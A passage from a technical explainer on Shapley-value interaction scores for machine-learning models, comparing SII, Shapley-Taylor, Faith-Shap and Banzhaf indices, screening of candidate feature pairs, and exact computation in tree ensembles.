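One objection to conditional filling is that it attributes to the model dependence that exists only in the data, as with the −1.6 for an additive model. It is also hard to carry out. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that it requires an additional model of how the features are related. Errors in that model directly affect the pair differences. For example, estimating the correlation as 0.6 instead of 0.8 would change the −1.6 to −1.2.

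Chen and colleagues use two experiments to support their view that the choice depends on the purpose. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by contribution, and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the ranking from background filling. The setup nearly guarantees this result, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average removes exactly the contribution that background filling assigns to it.

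The second experiment fitted a sparse linear model to gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 out of 1,000 genes, plus noise. Such a model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread the credit over each group. Both experiments concern contributions in additive models, so they support the general distinction but do not test rankings of pairs. In the gene experiment, any pair that conditional filling ranked highly would have reflected redundancy between genes.

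### Auditing a model and studying the data

Background filling is the better choice for auditing a model, on the log-odds scale if the model is a classifier that adds up log-odds. If the model only adds the effects of two features, their pair difference is zero for every background row, so a nonzero value proves that the features interact in the model. This holds exactly only if all four terms of the pair difference use the same rows, as they do in Oh's method. Otherwise, sampling noise can look like a weak interaction. Filom and colleagues report that the documentation of the most common tool for tree models recommends 100 to 1,000 rows, and the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of rows. A fixed baseline is an alternative if there is a natural case to compare with, such as an applicant who was barely accepted.

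An auditor should still look at the hybrid inputs behind any pair of strongly correlated features, because the model may combine the two features only on inputs that never occur in practice. Blücher and colleagues also warn that ignoring dependence leaves explanations open to simple attacks. A developer with something to hide could train a model to recognise unrealistic inputs and behave harmlessly on them. Path-dependent filling is acceptable for a quick look at a tree model, but an auditor could not defend a list of interactions that might change if someone rebuilt the same function as a different tree.

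Conditional filling suits someone who uses the model only to study the data, such as a biologist looking for groups of genes that carry the same information about a disease. Its pair differences mix redundancy with real joint effects, so it helps to compute the background version as well. If a pair is strong under conditional filling but zero under background filling, the cause is usually dependence between features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes a similar contrast in what remains of a game after subtracting the closest additive game. The remainder reflects dependent features under conditional filling and model terms such as x₁x₂ under background filling.

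## Choosing a score for each pair

The removal rule and the output scale determine every pair difference, but not how to average a pair's differences over its contexts. Several averages are in use, and they agree when no set of more than two features has a nonzero dividend. When larger sets do have nonzero dividends, each average adds a different fraction of them to the pair scores, which can change the ranking of the pairs.

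### The Shapley interaction index

The score behind SHAP's own interaction values is the Shapley interaction index, or SII. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived it from a few axioms for players in any cooperative game. For two features i and j out of n, it is

SII(i, j) = sum over all contexts S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × pair difference in S

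Each context size gets the same total weight, 1/(n − 1), split equally among the contexts of that size. With 30 features, the one context in which all the others are removed therefore counts as much as the 40 million contexts with 14 known features combined.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe a random process that produces these weights. Glue i and j together into a single player, let the n − 1 players join in a random order, and take the pair difference in the context of whatever joined before the glued pair. This also shows what happens to the dividend of a larger set W. It enters the pair difference only if all the other members of W are already known, so the glued pair has to come last among |W| − 1 players. The probability of that is 1/(|W| − 1), which gives a much shorter formula:

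SII(i, j) = sum over all W containing i and j of I(W) / (|W| − 1)

A pair's score is the sum of its own dividend, half the dividend of each triple that contains the pair, a third of the dividend of each group of four features that contains it, and so on.

### Other averages

The other scores use the same pair differences with different weights. To compare them, imagine that each feature outside the pair is known with probability p, independently of the rest. The dividend of a set with w members then enters the pair difference with probability p^(w − 2), because its other w − 2 members must all be known. Each score corresponds to a way of choosing p, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, show for most of them:

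- The bare dividend of the pair sets p to 0, so larger sets add nothing.
- The Banzhaf interaction index sets p to 1/2, which gives every context the same weight.
- SII draws p evenly from the range between 0 and 1.
- The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues favours small values of p, with density 2(1 − p).
- Faith-Shap, which Tsai and colleagues propose, favours middling values, with density 6p(1 − p).
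- The chaining index favours large values, with density 2p. Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, introduced it.

Averaging p^(w − 2) over each of these distributions gives the share of a set's dividend that every pair inside the set receives:

| Size of the set | Dividend | Shapley-Taylor | Banzhaf | Faith-Shap | SII | Chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
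| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| w (above 2) | 0 | 2/(w(w − 1)) | 1/2^(w − 2) | 6/(w(w + 1)) | 1/(w − 1) | 2/w |

In the Shapley-Taylor column, each of the w(w − 1)/2 pairs in a set of w features gets an equal share of the set's dividend. In any given joining order, the whole dividend goes to the last two members of the set to join.

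When there are many features, the Banzhaf index gives very little weight to contexts that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 30 features, 96% of its weight falls on contexts in which 9 to 19 of the other 28 are known.

### A game in which the choice reverses the ranking

Suppose a model computes x₁x₂ + 2.4·x₃x₄x₅, all five inputs equal 1, and a removed feature counts as 0. The game has only two dividends, I(1,2) = 1 and I(3,4,5) = 2.4, and these are the scores:

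| Score | Pair 1 and 2 | Each pair among 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | 1 | 1.6 |
| SII, Faith-Shap, Banzhaf | 1 | 1.2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0.8 |
| Dividend | 1 | 0 |

SII ranks the three pairs from the triple in the top three places and the pair of features 1 and 2 fourth, while Shapley-Taylor ranks the pair of features 1 and 2 first. The triple's pairs overtake that pair when the triple's dividend exceeds 1.5 for chaining, 2 for SII, Faith-Shap and Banzhaf, and 3 for Shapley-Taylor. They never overtake it when pairs are scored by their bare dividends.

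Both rankings are valid. Features 3 and 4 have no joint effect when feature 5 is removed, but when feature 5 is known, their pair difference is 2.4, the largest in the game. SII averages these two cases. By Roubens and Grabisch's recursive axiom, the SII of two features is also one feature's contribution when the other is always known, minus its contribution when the other is always removed. If feature 4 is always known, features 3 and 5 share the 2.4 equally, so feature 3 contributes 1.2. If feature 4 is always removed, feature 3 contributes nothing. The difference, 1.2, is the SII of features 3 and 4.

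Still, a reader who sees "features 3 and 4: 1.2" will probably not guess that a third feature is essential. The pair's dividend shows that something is missing. It is cheap to compute, because it needs only outputs with at most two features known. If a pair's SII differs from its dividend, at least one larger set must be involved. (If the two are equal, larger sets may still be present and cancel out.)

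### The SHAP interaction matrix

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, turned SII into a matrix with one row and one column per feature. They split each pair's SII in half and put one half in each of the pair's two cells. The diagonal holds the main effects, which they define as whatever is left of the contributions:

main effect of i = φ(i) − half the sum of SII(i, j) over all other features j

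One of their examples is a small decision tree that predicts a risk of 80 if a patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. The average risk is 20. This is the AND function from earlier, multiplied by 80, so each symptom has a single dividend of 20 and the pair has a joint dividend of 20. Each symptom therefore contributes 30. The matrix has 20 in each diagonal cell and 10 in each of the other two, and the four cells add up to 60, the difference between the prediction and the average.

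Each off-diagonal cell thus holds half of the pair's score. This doesn't affect the ranking of pairs, but anyone comparing a cell with a main effect or a score from other software has to double the cell's value first.

The five-feature game gives this matrix:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
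| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Each row sums to its feature's contribution (0.5 for features 1 and 2, 0.8 for features 3, 4 and 5), and the whole matrix sums to 3.4, as it should. But features 3, 4 and 5 have main effects of −0.4, even though none of them has any effect alone and nothing in the model lowers the output.

The main effects are negative because SII's pair scores add up to too much. Each of the triple's three pairs gets 1.2, for a total of 3.6, but the triple adds only 2.4, so the main effects must offset the extra 1.2. In general, each feature's contribution includes 1/w of the dividend of any set of w features it belongs to. Subtracting half of each of the feature's pair scores removes 1/2 of that dividend, which leaves 1/w − 1/2 of it in the main effect. This fraction is zero for pairs, −1/6 for triples, and approaches −1/2 as w grows.

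*Explainable AI for Trees* presents the matrix as a way to separate main effects from interactions. The matrix does this only if the model has no interactions among three or more features. A feature's single dividend, v({i}), is a better measure of what the feature does alone than the diagonal.

### Including larger sets

The SHAP matrix of Lundberg and colleagues covers only single features and pairs. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* extends it to larger sets with n-Shapley values, which other papers call k-SII. An explanation of order 1 consists of the features' Shapley values. One of order 2 contains the same numbers as the SHAP matrix, except that the two halves of each pair score are added together. At order 3, every triple gets its SII. To keep the total unchanged, each pair in the triple loses half of that SII, and each single feature in it gains a sixth.

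In the five-feature game, the triple's SII is 2.4. The score of each pair in the triple falls from 1.2 to 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and the score of each single feature in it rises from −0.4 to −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. The only nonzero scores left are 1 for the pair {1, 2} and 2.4 for the triple {3, 4, 5}, which are the game's two dividends. Going up to order n gives the dividends of any game.

So the score of a pair in such an explanation depends on the maximum size of the sets it lists. If the explanation stops at pairs, the triple's effect is included in the pairs' scores. Order 3 removes this distortion for triples, but not for larger sets, and it makes the explanation much longer because 30 features form 4,060 triples.

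### Why the axioms leave a choice

Three of Shapley's axioms carry over easily to pairs. The scores for a sum of games should be the sum of the scores for each game, features that are interchangeable in the game should get the same scores, and a feature that never changes the game's value should have zero interaction with every other feature. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) recall in *SHAP-IQ* that any weighted sum of pair differences satisfies these three axioms if its weights depend only on the size of the context. All the scores above have this form.

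Efficiency settles what remains undecided in single-feature scores, but not in pair scores. Suppose a triple has a dividend of 1, and each of its three pairs receives a and each of its three features receives b. Efficiency then requires 3a + 3b = 1, which is one equation with two unknowns. Shapley-Taylor uses a = 1/3 and b = 0, while Faith-Shap and the SHAP matrix use a = 1/2 and b = −1/6.

Each score therefore needs another axiom:

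- SII and the Banzhaf index use the recursive axiom. They differ in the single-feature values they start from, which are Shapley values for SII and Banzhaf values for the Banzhaf index.
- Shapley-Taylor uses efficiency and what Dhamdhere and colleagues call interaction distribution. No part of a joint effect may go to single features, so their scores are simply their single dividends.
- Faith-Shap uses efficiency and faithfulness. The scores must be the coefficients that reproduce the game best, in a sense that the next part explains.

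Banzhaf values satisfy a different kind of efficiency, in which a feature made by merging two others gets the sum of their values, but they don't add up to the prediction. In the five-feature game they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which sum to 2.8 instead of 3.4. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) describes the chaining index as the choice for another axiom, which concerns partnerships, sets whose members affect the game only when all of them are present. This axiom requires the interaction of the whole partnership to be proportional to the contribution of a member.

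Tsai and colleagues object that the recursive and interaction distribution axioms are less natural than Shapley's and serve to single out one score. The objection has some merit, but faithfulness isn't a neutral choice, because the result still depends on how the fit weights the coalitions. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues say the right way to extend the Shapley value to interactions is an open question.

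### Adding up to the prediction or fitting the game

Dhamdhere and colleagues object to SII because it inflates interactions. In the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, with all inputs 1 and removed inputs 0, they expect main effects of 1 and pair scores of c/3, which Shapley-Taylor gives. SII gives each pair c/2, for a total of 1.5c instead of c. They write that the main effects under SII are 1 − c/3 and turn negative when c exceeds 3, but their own definition gives 1 − c/6, which turns negative when c exceeds 6. For a product of n features, the pairs' SII scores add up to n/2 times the product's dividend.

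Dhamdhere and colleagues' other example is a majority vote among three features, which is worth 1 once at least two are known. No feature is worth anything alone, yet every pair has an SII of zero. The pair difference is 1 when the third feature is removed and −1 when it is known, and SII weights the two cases equally. Shapley-Taylor puts 2/3 of its weight on the case where the third feature is removed, which gives a score of 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this more sensible. But opposite effects can cancel in any average, and in other games they can give a Shapley-Taylor score of zero too.

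Tsai and colleagues provide one. Eleven people work on a task that takes at least two. Each adds 1 to the result, but every pair in the group costs 0.2 through friction, so one would expect a pair score near −0.2. Shapley-Taylor gives 0. A group of one achieves nothing, so all single scores are 0, and the full group also achieves 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0, which leaves the 55 pairs nothing to share. If the friction is only 0.1, Shapley-Taylor even gives a positive score:

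| Score | Friction of 0.1 per pair | Friction of 0.2 per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.1 | 0 |
| SII | 0 | −0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.091 | −0.191 |
| Banzhaf | −0.113 | −0.213 |

The cause is the rule that nobody can work alone. With friction of 0.1, the pair difference is 1.9 when nobody else is present (the empty context), −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 in every other context. Shapley-Taylor puts 18% of its weight on the empty context, SII 10%, Faith-Shap less than 5% and Banzhaf 0.2%. In a second game by Tsai and colleagues, with economies of scale and another exception for groups of one, the expected sign is positive. Faith-Shap gives 0.07, SII −0.12 and Shapley-Taylor −0.29. Both games favour scores that give little weight to small coalitions, because the exceptions occur there. If the exceptions occurred in mid-sized coalitions, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap would do worse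 instead.

These examples reflect a disagreement about what the scores are for. Dhamdhere and colleagues want to divide a prediction among features and pairs. In a film-review classifier, for example, they attribute 78% of the total change in the output to a negation in "won't be disappointed". This percentage is meaningful only if all the scores add up to the total change. Tsai and colleagues also want the scores to predict what the model outputs when only some features are known. They add up the scores of all single features and pairs in a coalition and compare the sum with the coalition's actual worth. Faith-Shap is the set of scores that minimizes the weighted squared error of these predictions. A coalition of s features has a weight proportional to 1/[C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The scores must fit the empty and full coalitions exactly,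 which gives efficiency.

The triple in the five-feature game shows the difference:

| Known among 3, 4 and 5 | Actual worth | Faith-Shap or SHAP matrix | Shapley-Taylor | Dividends up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| two | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| all three | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

Shapley-Taylor is exact when one feature is known but off by 0.8 when two are. Faith-Shap spreads the error over both cases, which halves the weighted squared error. This explains its main effects of −0.4, which make no sense as effects of single features but are reasonable as coefficients of a fitted formula. Dividends up to pairs fit every incomplete coalition of the triple exactly but miss the prediction itself by 2.4.

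Faith-Shap, SII and the Banzhaf index all give pair scores that fit the game best under some weighting of coalitions. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls Faith-Shap the principled choice when fidelity matters because SII and Shapley-Taylor lack its guarantee of the best fit, but for pairs this criticism of SII is too strong. Muschalik and colleagues point out that pairwise SII, together with the matching main effects, also minimises a weighted error, with slightly different weights. Tsai and colleagues prove that Banzhaf pair scores give the best fit when every coalition counts equally, provided that single features and a constant are fitted with them. All three indices give the same score to a pair in a three-feature product and differ only for larger products. In a ten-feature product, SII gives a pair twice the score that Faith-Shap does.

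### Models for which the choice matters

The examples above are all constructed games. In a trained model, the choice of score matters to the extent that the model combines more than two features at once. Bordt and von Luxburg prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order 2 all give the same scores if the model is a sum of functions of at most two features each. This holds for background filling, and for conditional filling if the features are independent.

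For boosted trees of depth 2, the choice of score makes no difference as long as one explains the sum of the trees' outputs. Each path through a tree tests at most two features, so no set of three or more features has a nonzero dividend. Converting the sum into a probability can give these larger sets nonzero dividends.

Other models depend heavily on larger sets. Bordt and von Luxburg computed all the dividends for several classifiers and found very high degrees of interaction in a random forest that predicts income from census data. They found the same in a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples, even though it tended to be less accurate than a model with no interactions. For models like these, a ranking by SII may consist largely of pairs whose scores come mainly from larger sets.

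Sampling noise can produce a similar leak. Bordt and von Luxburg tested functions consisting of a single joint effect of several features, arranged like a checkerboard in several dimensions. When they estimated the values of the game from too few samples, false effects appeared in smaller sets of features. For a three-way effect, these false effects vanished with enough samples. For a seven-way effect, they could reliably detect a large interaction, but estimating it precisely would have required an impractical number of samples.

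For ranking the pairs behind one prediction, SII is a sensible default. It has a clear meaning as a change in one feature's contribution, and it takes account of contexts of every size. Listing each pair's dividend next to it reveals most of the cases in which a third feature is involved. Other purposes call for other scores:

| Purpose | Score | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how much one feature's contribution depends on another | SII | Includes half of every triple's dividend |
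| Divide the prediction among pairs and the effects of features acting alone | Shapley-Taylor | Sensitive to contexts with few known features |
| Predict the output when some values are unknown | Faith-Shap | Main effects are only coefficients of a fit |
| Do the same with all coalitions counting equally | Banzhaf | Scores don't add up to the prediction |
| Find pairs that interact without a third feature | Dividend | Misses effects that need a third feature |
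| Distinguish pairs from triples | n-Shapley values of order 3 | Long, and still distorted by sets of four or more |

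## Cutting down the candidate pairs

Scoring every pair is wasteful if most features do not interact with any other, whichever score is used. Two features can interact only if each interacts with at least one other feature, so one can first test each feature individually for interactions and then form pairs only from those that have them.

### A test for single features

The test measures the effect of feature i twice. With no other value known, the effect is the single dividend, v({i}). With all the others known, it is the drop in v when only i is removed, which contains the whole dividend of every set that i belongs to. Subtracting one from the other leaves the interactions:

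[v(all features) − v(all except i)] − v({i}) = sum of the dividends of all sets of two or more features that contain i

For 1 OR 1, a feature's effect is 0 when it is added last and 1/4 when it is added first, so the difference is 0 − 1/4 = −1/4. If the model just adds the feature's effect to the rest, the difference is zero. Testing 100 features takes only 202 coalitions: the empty one, the full one, and two for each feature (the feature alone, and all the features except it).

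The remainder from an earlier section, φ(i) − v({i}), contains the same dividends, but only the feature's share of each. The dividends can cancel even when counted in full. In the model (a − d) × (b − c) from the same section, for instance, the difference is still zero for all four features.

Oh deals with this by computing the difference separately for each background row and averaging the absolute values. Each row then serves as a baseline with its own dividends, and dividends that cancel for one baseline seldom cancel for all of them. Suppose that a, b, c and d are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that all four are 1 in the input. For feature a, the difference for one row is (a′ − 1) × (b′ − c′), where a′, b′ and c′ are the row's values. It is 1 in an eighth of the rows, −1 in another eighth and 0 in the rest. The average difference is therefore 0, but the average absolute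 difference is 1/4.

### Why small single effects prove nothing

A more obvious shortcut is to look for interactions only among the features with the largest effects. The next table compares four ways of ranking features. All inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each row gives the numbers for one of the features involved.

| Model and input | Effect alone | Contribution | Difference, ordinary average | Difference, average absolute value |
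|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁/2 plus other terms, x₁ = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| OR at (1,1) | 1/4 | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| XOR at (1,0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (a − d) × (b − c), all 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

One of Oh's test functions is the XOR of x₁ and x₂, plus 0.5·x₃. Ranking its features by the effect alone puts x₁ and x₂ last, behind x₃, which interacts with nothing. Screening on this ranking would generally keep x₃ and discard the model's only interacting pair. Accepting a pair when just one of its features passes doesn't help, because neither x₁ nor x₂ passes.

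Ranking by contribution keeps the XOR features but drops all four features in the last row. It would also drop x₁ in the earlier example x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where x₁'s contribution was zero.

Only the last column separates the interacting features from the additive one in all four cases, but it produces false alarms. For example, for the product x₁x₂ at the input (0, 0), with each feature equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the pair difference averages to zero, but its average absolute value is 4/9. Both features would pass the test, and only the pair score would show that they have no joint effect on this prediction.

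Fitted models also produce false positives. Oh points out that tree ensembles change their output in steps, so individual background rows can show differences even for features that act additively. These errors largely cancel in an ordinary average but add up when absolute values are averaged. If a classifier adds up log-odds but the explanation is of its probabilities, nearly every feature with any effect will show some interaction, and the test will discard few pairs.

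### Scoring pairs among the top 12

Oh turns the test into a two-stage procedure:

1. Compute the average absolute difference for every feature.
2. Keep the 12 features with the highest values.
3. Score the 66 pairs among them, using the pair difference with all other features known, averaged over the background rows.

The pair score in the last step uses only the fullest context, so it is the sum of the pair's own dividend and the entire dividend of every larger set that contains the pair. In the five-feature game of the previous section, each pair within the triple would score 2.4, twice its SII.

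With 100 features and 100 background rows, the model has to run this many times:

| | All 4,950 pairs | Top 12 only |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the features | none | 20,101 |
| Scoring the pairs | 505,001 | 6,600 |
| Total | 505,001 | 26,701 |

(Oh's own figure for the feature test is higher, about three runs per feature and row. Two are enough if one stores the outputs for the unmodified background rows, which are the same for every feature.)

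To measure the savings, Oh planted five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features and explained the predictions of random forests and boosted trees. Recall is the share of the five true pairs ranked in the top five.

| Features | Seconds, all pairs | Seconds, two stages | Recall, all pairs | Recall, two stages | Recall, SII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
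| 50 | 41.0 | 4.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 100 | not run | 9.0 | not run | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 200 | not run | 14.9 | not run | 0.61 | not run |

The screening ranked all ten interacting features in the top 12 at every size, and up to 50 features the two-stage procedure found as many pairs as scoring all of them. The missing pairs were lost in the pair scoring. SII found more of them, and with 25 and 50 features it also took less time than the two stages (2.6 and 2.4 seconds). The exact algorithm for tree models also found more, in similar time. The feature test is therefore worth keeping, but a better pair score should follow it. If the discarded features have no interactions, they can stay known throughout, because they don't change any pair difference. The 12 remaining features then form a smaller game with 4,096 coalitions, for which computing exact SII is often feasible.

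The experiment was easy for the screening because ten features interacted and the screening kept 12. Real models can have more interacting features. On a housing data set with 226 features, Oh found an active interaction for 7 to 17% of the features, depending on the model, or roughly 16 to 39 features per prediction. A cutoff of 12 would have dropped some of them. Keeping 40 features gives 780 pairs, which is only 3% of the 25,425 possible pairs.

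A generous cutoff also helps keep features that have a single strong interaction, because the test ranks features by the total of their interactions. A feature with 20 partners and a joint dividend of 0.1 with each has a total of 2, so it ranks above both members of a pair with a joint dividend of 1 and no other partners. Twelve features like the first would push that pair out of the top 12, even if it were the strongest in the model. Sorting the features and cutting below a clear drop in the values is safer than keeping a fixed number.

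With a generous cutoff, the test can be rough. With 10 background rows, the standard deviation of the averaged difference was about 25% of the feature's effect in context, across six data sets and six types of model. It fell to 8% with 100 rows and 3% with 500. These figures are for the ordinary average, but they suggest that a few dozen rows are enough to screen out the features that hardly interact. Using so few rows would help with slow models. For a random forest on the housing data, testing all 226 features with 100 rows took 32 seconds per prediction.

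### What contribution samples already reveal

If the contributions were estimated by sampling, the same samples are often enough to screen the features without running the model again. Each sample records how much v changes when feature i joins a coalition, and this change includes the dividends of all the sets that i completes.

With a fixed baseline, adding feature i changes the model's output by the same amount in every coalition if and only if i has no interactions. Two samples with different changes therefore prove that i interacts with at least one other feature. In the two-feature example from the first section, the first feature adds 4 in one order and 7 in the other, so one sample of each order is enough to show that the two features interact.

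Equal changes are weaker evidence, because the sampled coalitions may not include the ones that reveal an interaction. If a feature interacts only as part of a set of five, its effect differs only when it joins after the other four, which happens in a fifth of random orders. The chance of seeing no variation in 20 samples is then about 1%, and it is higher for larger sets.

Background data complicate this because Štrumbelj and Kononenko draw a new second input for every sample. Even an additive feature then makes varying changes, since it replaces a different value each time. To correct for this, we can use each second input for two random orders and compare the two changes. They are equal for an additive feature, and any difference between them comes from an interaction. This takes no extra runs, but the contributions become somewhat less precise because they are estimated from half as many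 second inputs.

The same samples are good for finding out which features have partners, but identifying the partners takes true pair differences, or at least a correction for the order of joining. Comparing the average change in i when j has already joined with the average when it hasn't can produce partners that don't exist. Suppose i has a joint dividend of 1 with k and no interaction with j. If j joined before i, then i probably joined late, so k has joined before i in two thirds of the orders. If j joined after i, k has joined before i in only one third. The comparison therefore gives 1/3 for j, even though j doesn't interact with i.

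### Shortcuts from a table of contributions

Many analysts have contributions for a whole data set, with one row per input and one column per feature. Pair scores for the same inputs can take far more computing time. *Explainable AI for Trees* estimates that model-agnostic sampling would take almost 2 CPU days for the contributions on its kidney disease data and more than 3 CPU years for the interaction values.

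Such a table is usually shown as dependence plots. Each point is one input, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. If a feature makes different contributions at the same value, the points spread out vertically. In the mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees*, many people have a recorded systolic blood pressure of 180 mmHg, but it affects their predicted risk by different amounts. Colouring the points by age shows that these amounts differ because high blood pressure raises the predicted risk more in younger people.

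The Python package SHAP can choose the colour automatically. If the user passes the whole table of contributions as the colour setting, SHAP colours the points by the feature that, according to its documentation, "seems to have the strongest interaction" with the plotted one. To order the candidates, it groups the contributions into bins by the plotted feature's value and looks for a correlation with each of the other features within the bins. This is only binning, according to the SHAP reference page, which refers readers who want true interaction values to an option in XGBoost, a program for training boosted trees.

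The R package shapviz has a similar function, and shapviz's *R/potential_interactions.R* contains the exact rule:

1. Divide the inputs into bins with similar values of the plotted feature. For n inputs, the number of bins is the smaller of √n and n/20, rounded up. (A feature with only a few distinct values gets one bin for each.)
2. Within each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the plotted feature's contribution from the value of another feature. Record R², the share of the variance that the line explains.
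3. Average R² over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of inputs.

The function does this for every other feature and sorts the results. If the table comes with SHAP interaction values, the function skips the rule and scores each pair by twice its mean absolute interaction value, because the matrix splits each pair's interaction into two halves.

This method handles XOR well. Among inputs with x₁ = 1, the contribution of x₁ is 1/4 when x₂ = 0 and −1/4 when x₂ = 1, so a line in x₂ fits it exactly, with an R² of 1. The method also works for (a − d) × (b − c), where b and c each explain half of the variation in a's contribution. Both interactions were hard to detect from the features' effects at a single input, but they become visible when the inputs vary.

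The rule also misses some interactions because it fits a straight line. In the model x₁x₂², with x₂ symmetric around zero, the contribution of x₁ depends on the square of x₂, and a line in x₂ explains none of it. The rule can also miss interactions with categorical features, since shapviz by default converts categories to numbers in whatever order they are stored.

R² also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If a feature's contribution hardly varies within the bins, a partner that explains all of this tiny variation still scores 1. An option in shapviz, off by default, multiplies R² by the variance in the bin to give larger effects more weight. A feature unrelated to the contribution also gets some R² by chance. With 1,000 inputs, there are 32 bins of about 31 inputs, and such a feature explains about 3% of the variance in a bin on average. Another option corrects for this.

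The main limitation of these functions is that they rank a feature's partners across a data set, not for one prediction. An interaction that affects 1% of the inputs barely changes the average, even if it determines the prediction being explained. A pair that is strong overall may also have no joint effect on a particular input. The rankings are therefore best used to propose candidates, which one can then score for the individual prediction. Taking the top three partners of each of 100 features gives at most 300 pairs to score.

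Correlations between features are a poor way to choose candidate pairs. *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation* (Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues, 2021) groups correlated features so that it can evaluate fewer coalitions and compute contributions faster. The groups depend only on the data, so they are the same for every model. Using them to find interactions would miss an XOR of two independent features and propose pairs of correlated features whose effects the model only adds together.

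### Detectors outside the Shapley family

Neural Interaction Detection, which Tsang, Cheng and Liu published in 2018, finds interacting features from a neural network's learned weights. A pair scores highly if both features have large weights into the same hidden unit and that unit strongly influences the output. The method doesn't require running the model, but it describes the network as a whole, so it can only propose candidate pairs for a single prediction.

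Archipelago, by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), perturbs the input instead. It takes each pair's difference in two contexts, one with all other features known and one with all of them removed, and averages the squares. Squaring prevents opposite signs from cancelling. In the majority vote among three features, Archipelago would therefore detect every pair, although each pair's SII is zero. However, it still has to test every pair, which takes about 10,000 coalitions for 100 features.

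Oh mentions both approaches but leaves them out of the 2026 benchmark, which mainly compares Shapley-based scores that work for any model. The only detector in the benchmark not based on Shapley values is Friedman's H-statistic, the share of a pair's joint partial dependence that the two features' separate effects don't explain. H took about 110 seconds per random forest and ranked all the true pairs first for those models, but its precision fell to 54% for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks. This is likely because H is a share, so a pair with hardly any effect can still score highly. When Oh instead averaged the pair scores of individual predictions over the test inputs, the true pairs came first for every type of model. Averaging pair scores over a few dozen predictions is therefore the safer way to choose candidates for a whole data set.

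## Computing all pairs exactly in tree models

In decision trees and ensembles of them, such as random forests and boosted trees, the tree structure shows which pairs of features can interact. Several algorithms use this structure to compute every pair's SII, exactly or to within rounding error, so there is no need to guess which pairs are worth scoring. XGBoost has included the newest of these algorithms since June 2026.

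### Each leaf is a product

A complete input reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, and the value of that leaf is the output. When some features are removed, the expected output is a sum over all leaves, each weighted by the chance of reaching it. Under path-dependent filling, this chance is a product with one factor for each feature on the path from the root to the leaf:

- If feature i is known, its factor k(i) is 1 if the input passes all the path's tests on i, and 0 otherwise.
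- If feature i is removed, its factor w(i) is the share of training examples that follow the path at the split on i. (If the path splits on i more than once, multiply the shares.)

The pair difference for features i and j combines four such products. They differ only in the factors for i and j, so for one leaf the result is

leaf value × [k(i) − w(i)] × [k(j) − w(j)] × the factors of the other features

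If a feature isn't on the path, both its factors are 1 and its bracket is zero. Two features can therefore interact only if at least one path tests both. A path with six splits contains at most 15 pairs, so 100 trees with 64 leaves each can produce at most 96,000 interacting pairs. With 1,000 features, that already rules out four fifths of the 499,500 possible pairs, and usually many more, because neighbouring paths share most of their splits. (This applies to the sum of the trees' outputs, not to probabilities computed from it.)

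The smallest example is a tree that splits evenly on two features and returns 8 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. This is the fever-and-cough tree from earlier at a tenth of the scale. For an input that meets both conditions, only the leaf with value 8 matters, and both features have k = 1 and w = 1/2. The expected output is 8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2 with neither value known, 4 with either one known and 8 with both. The pair difference is

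8 × (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/2) = 2

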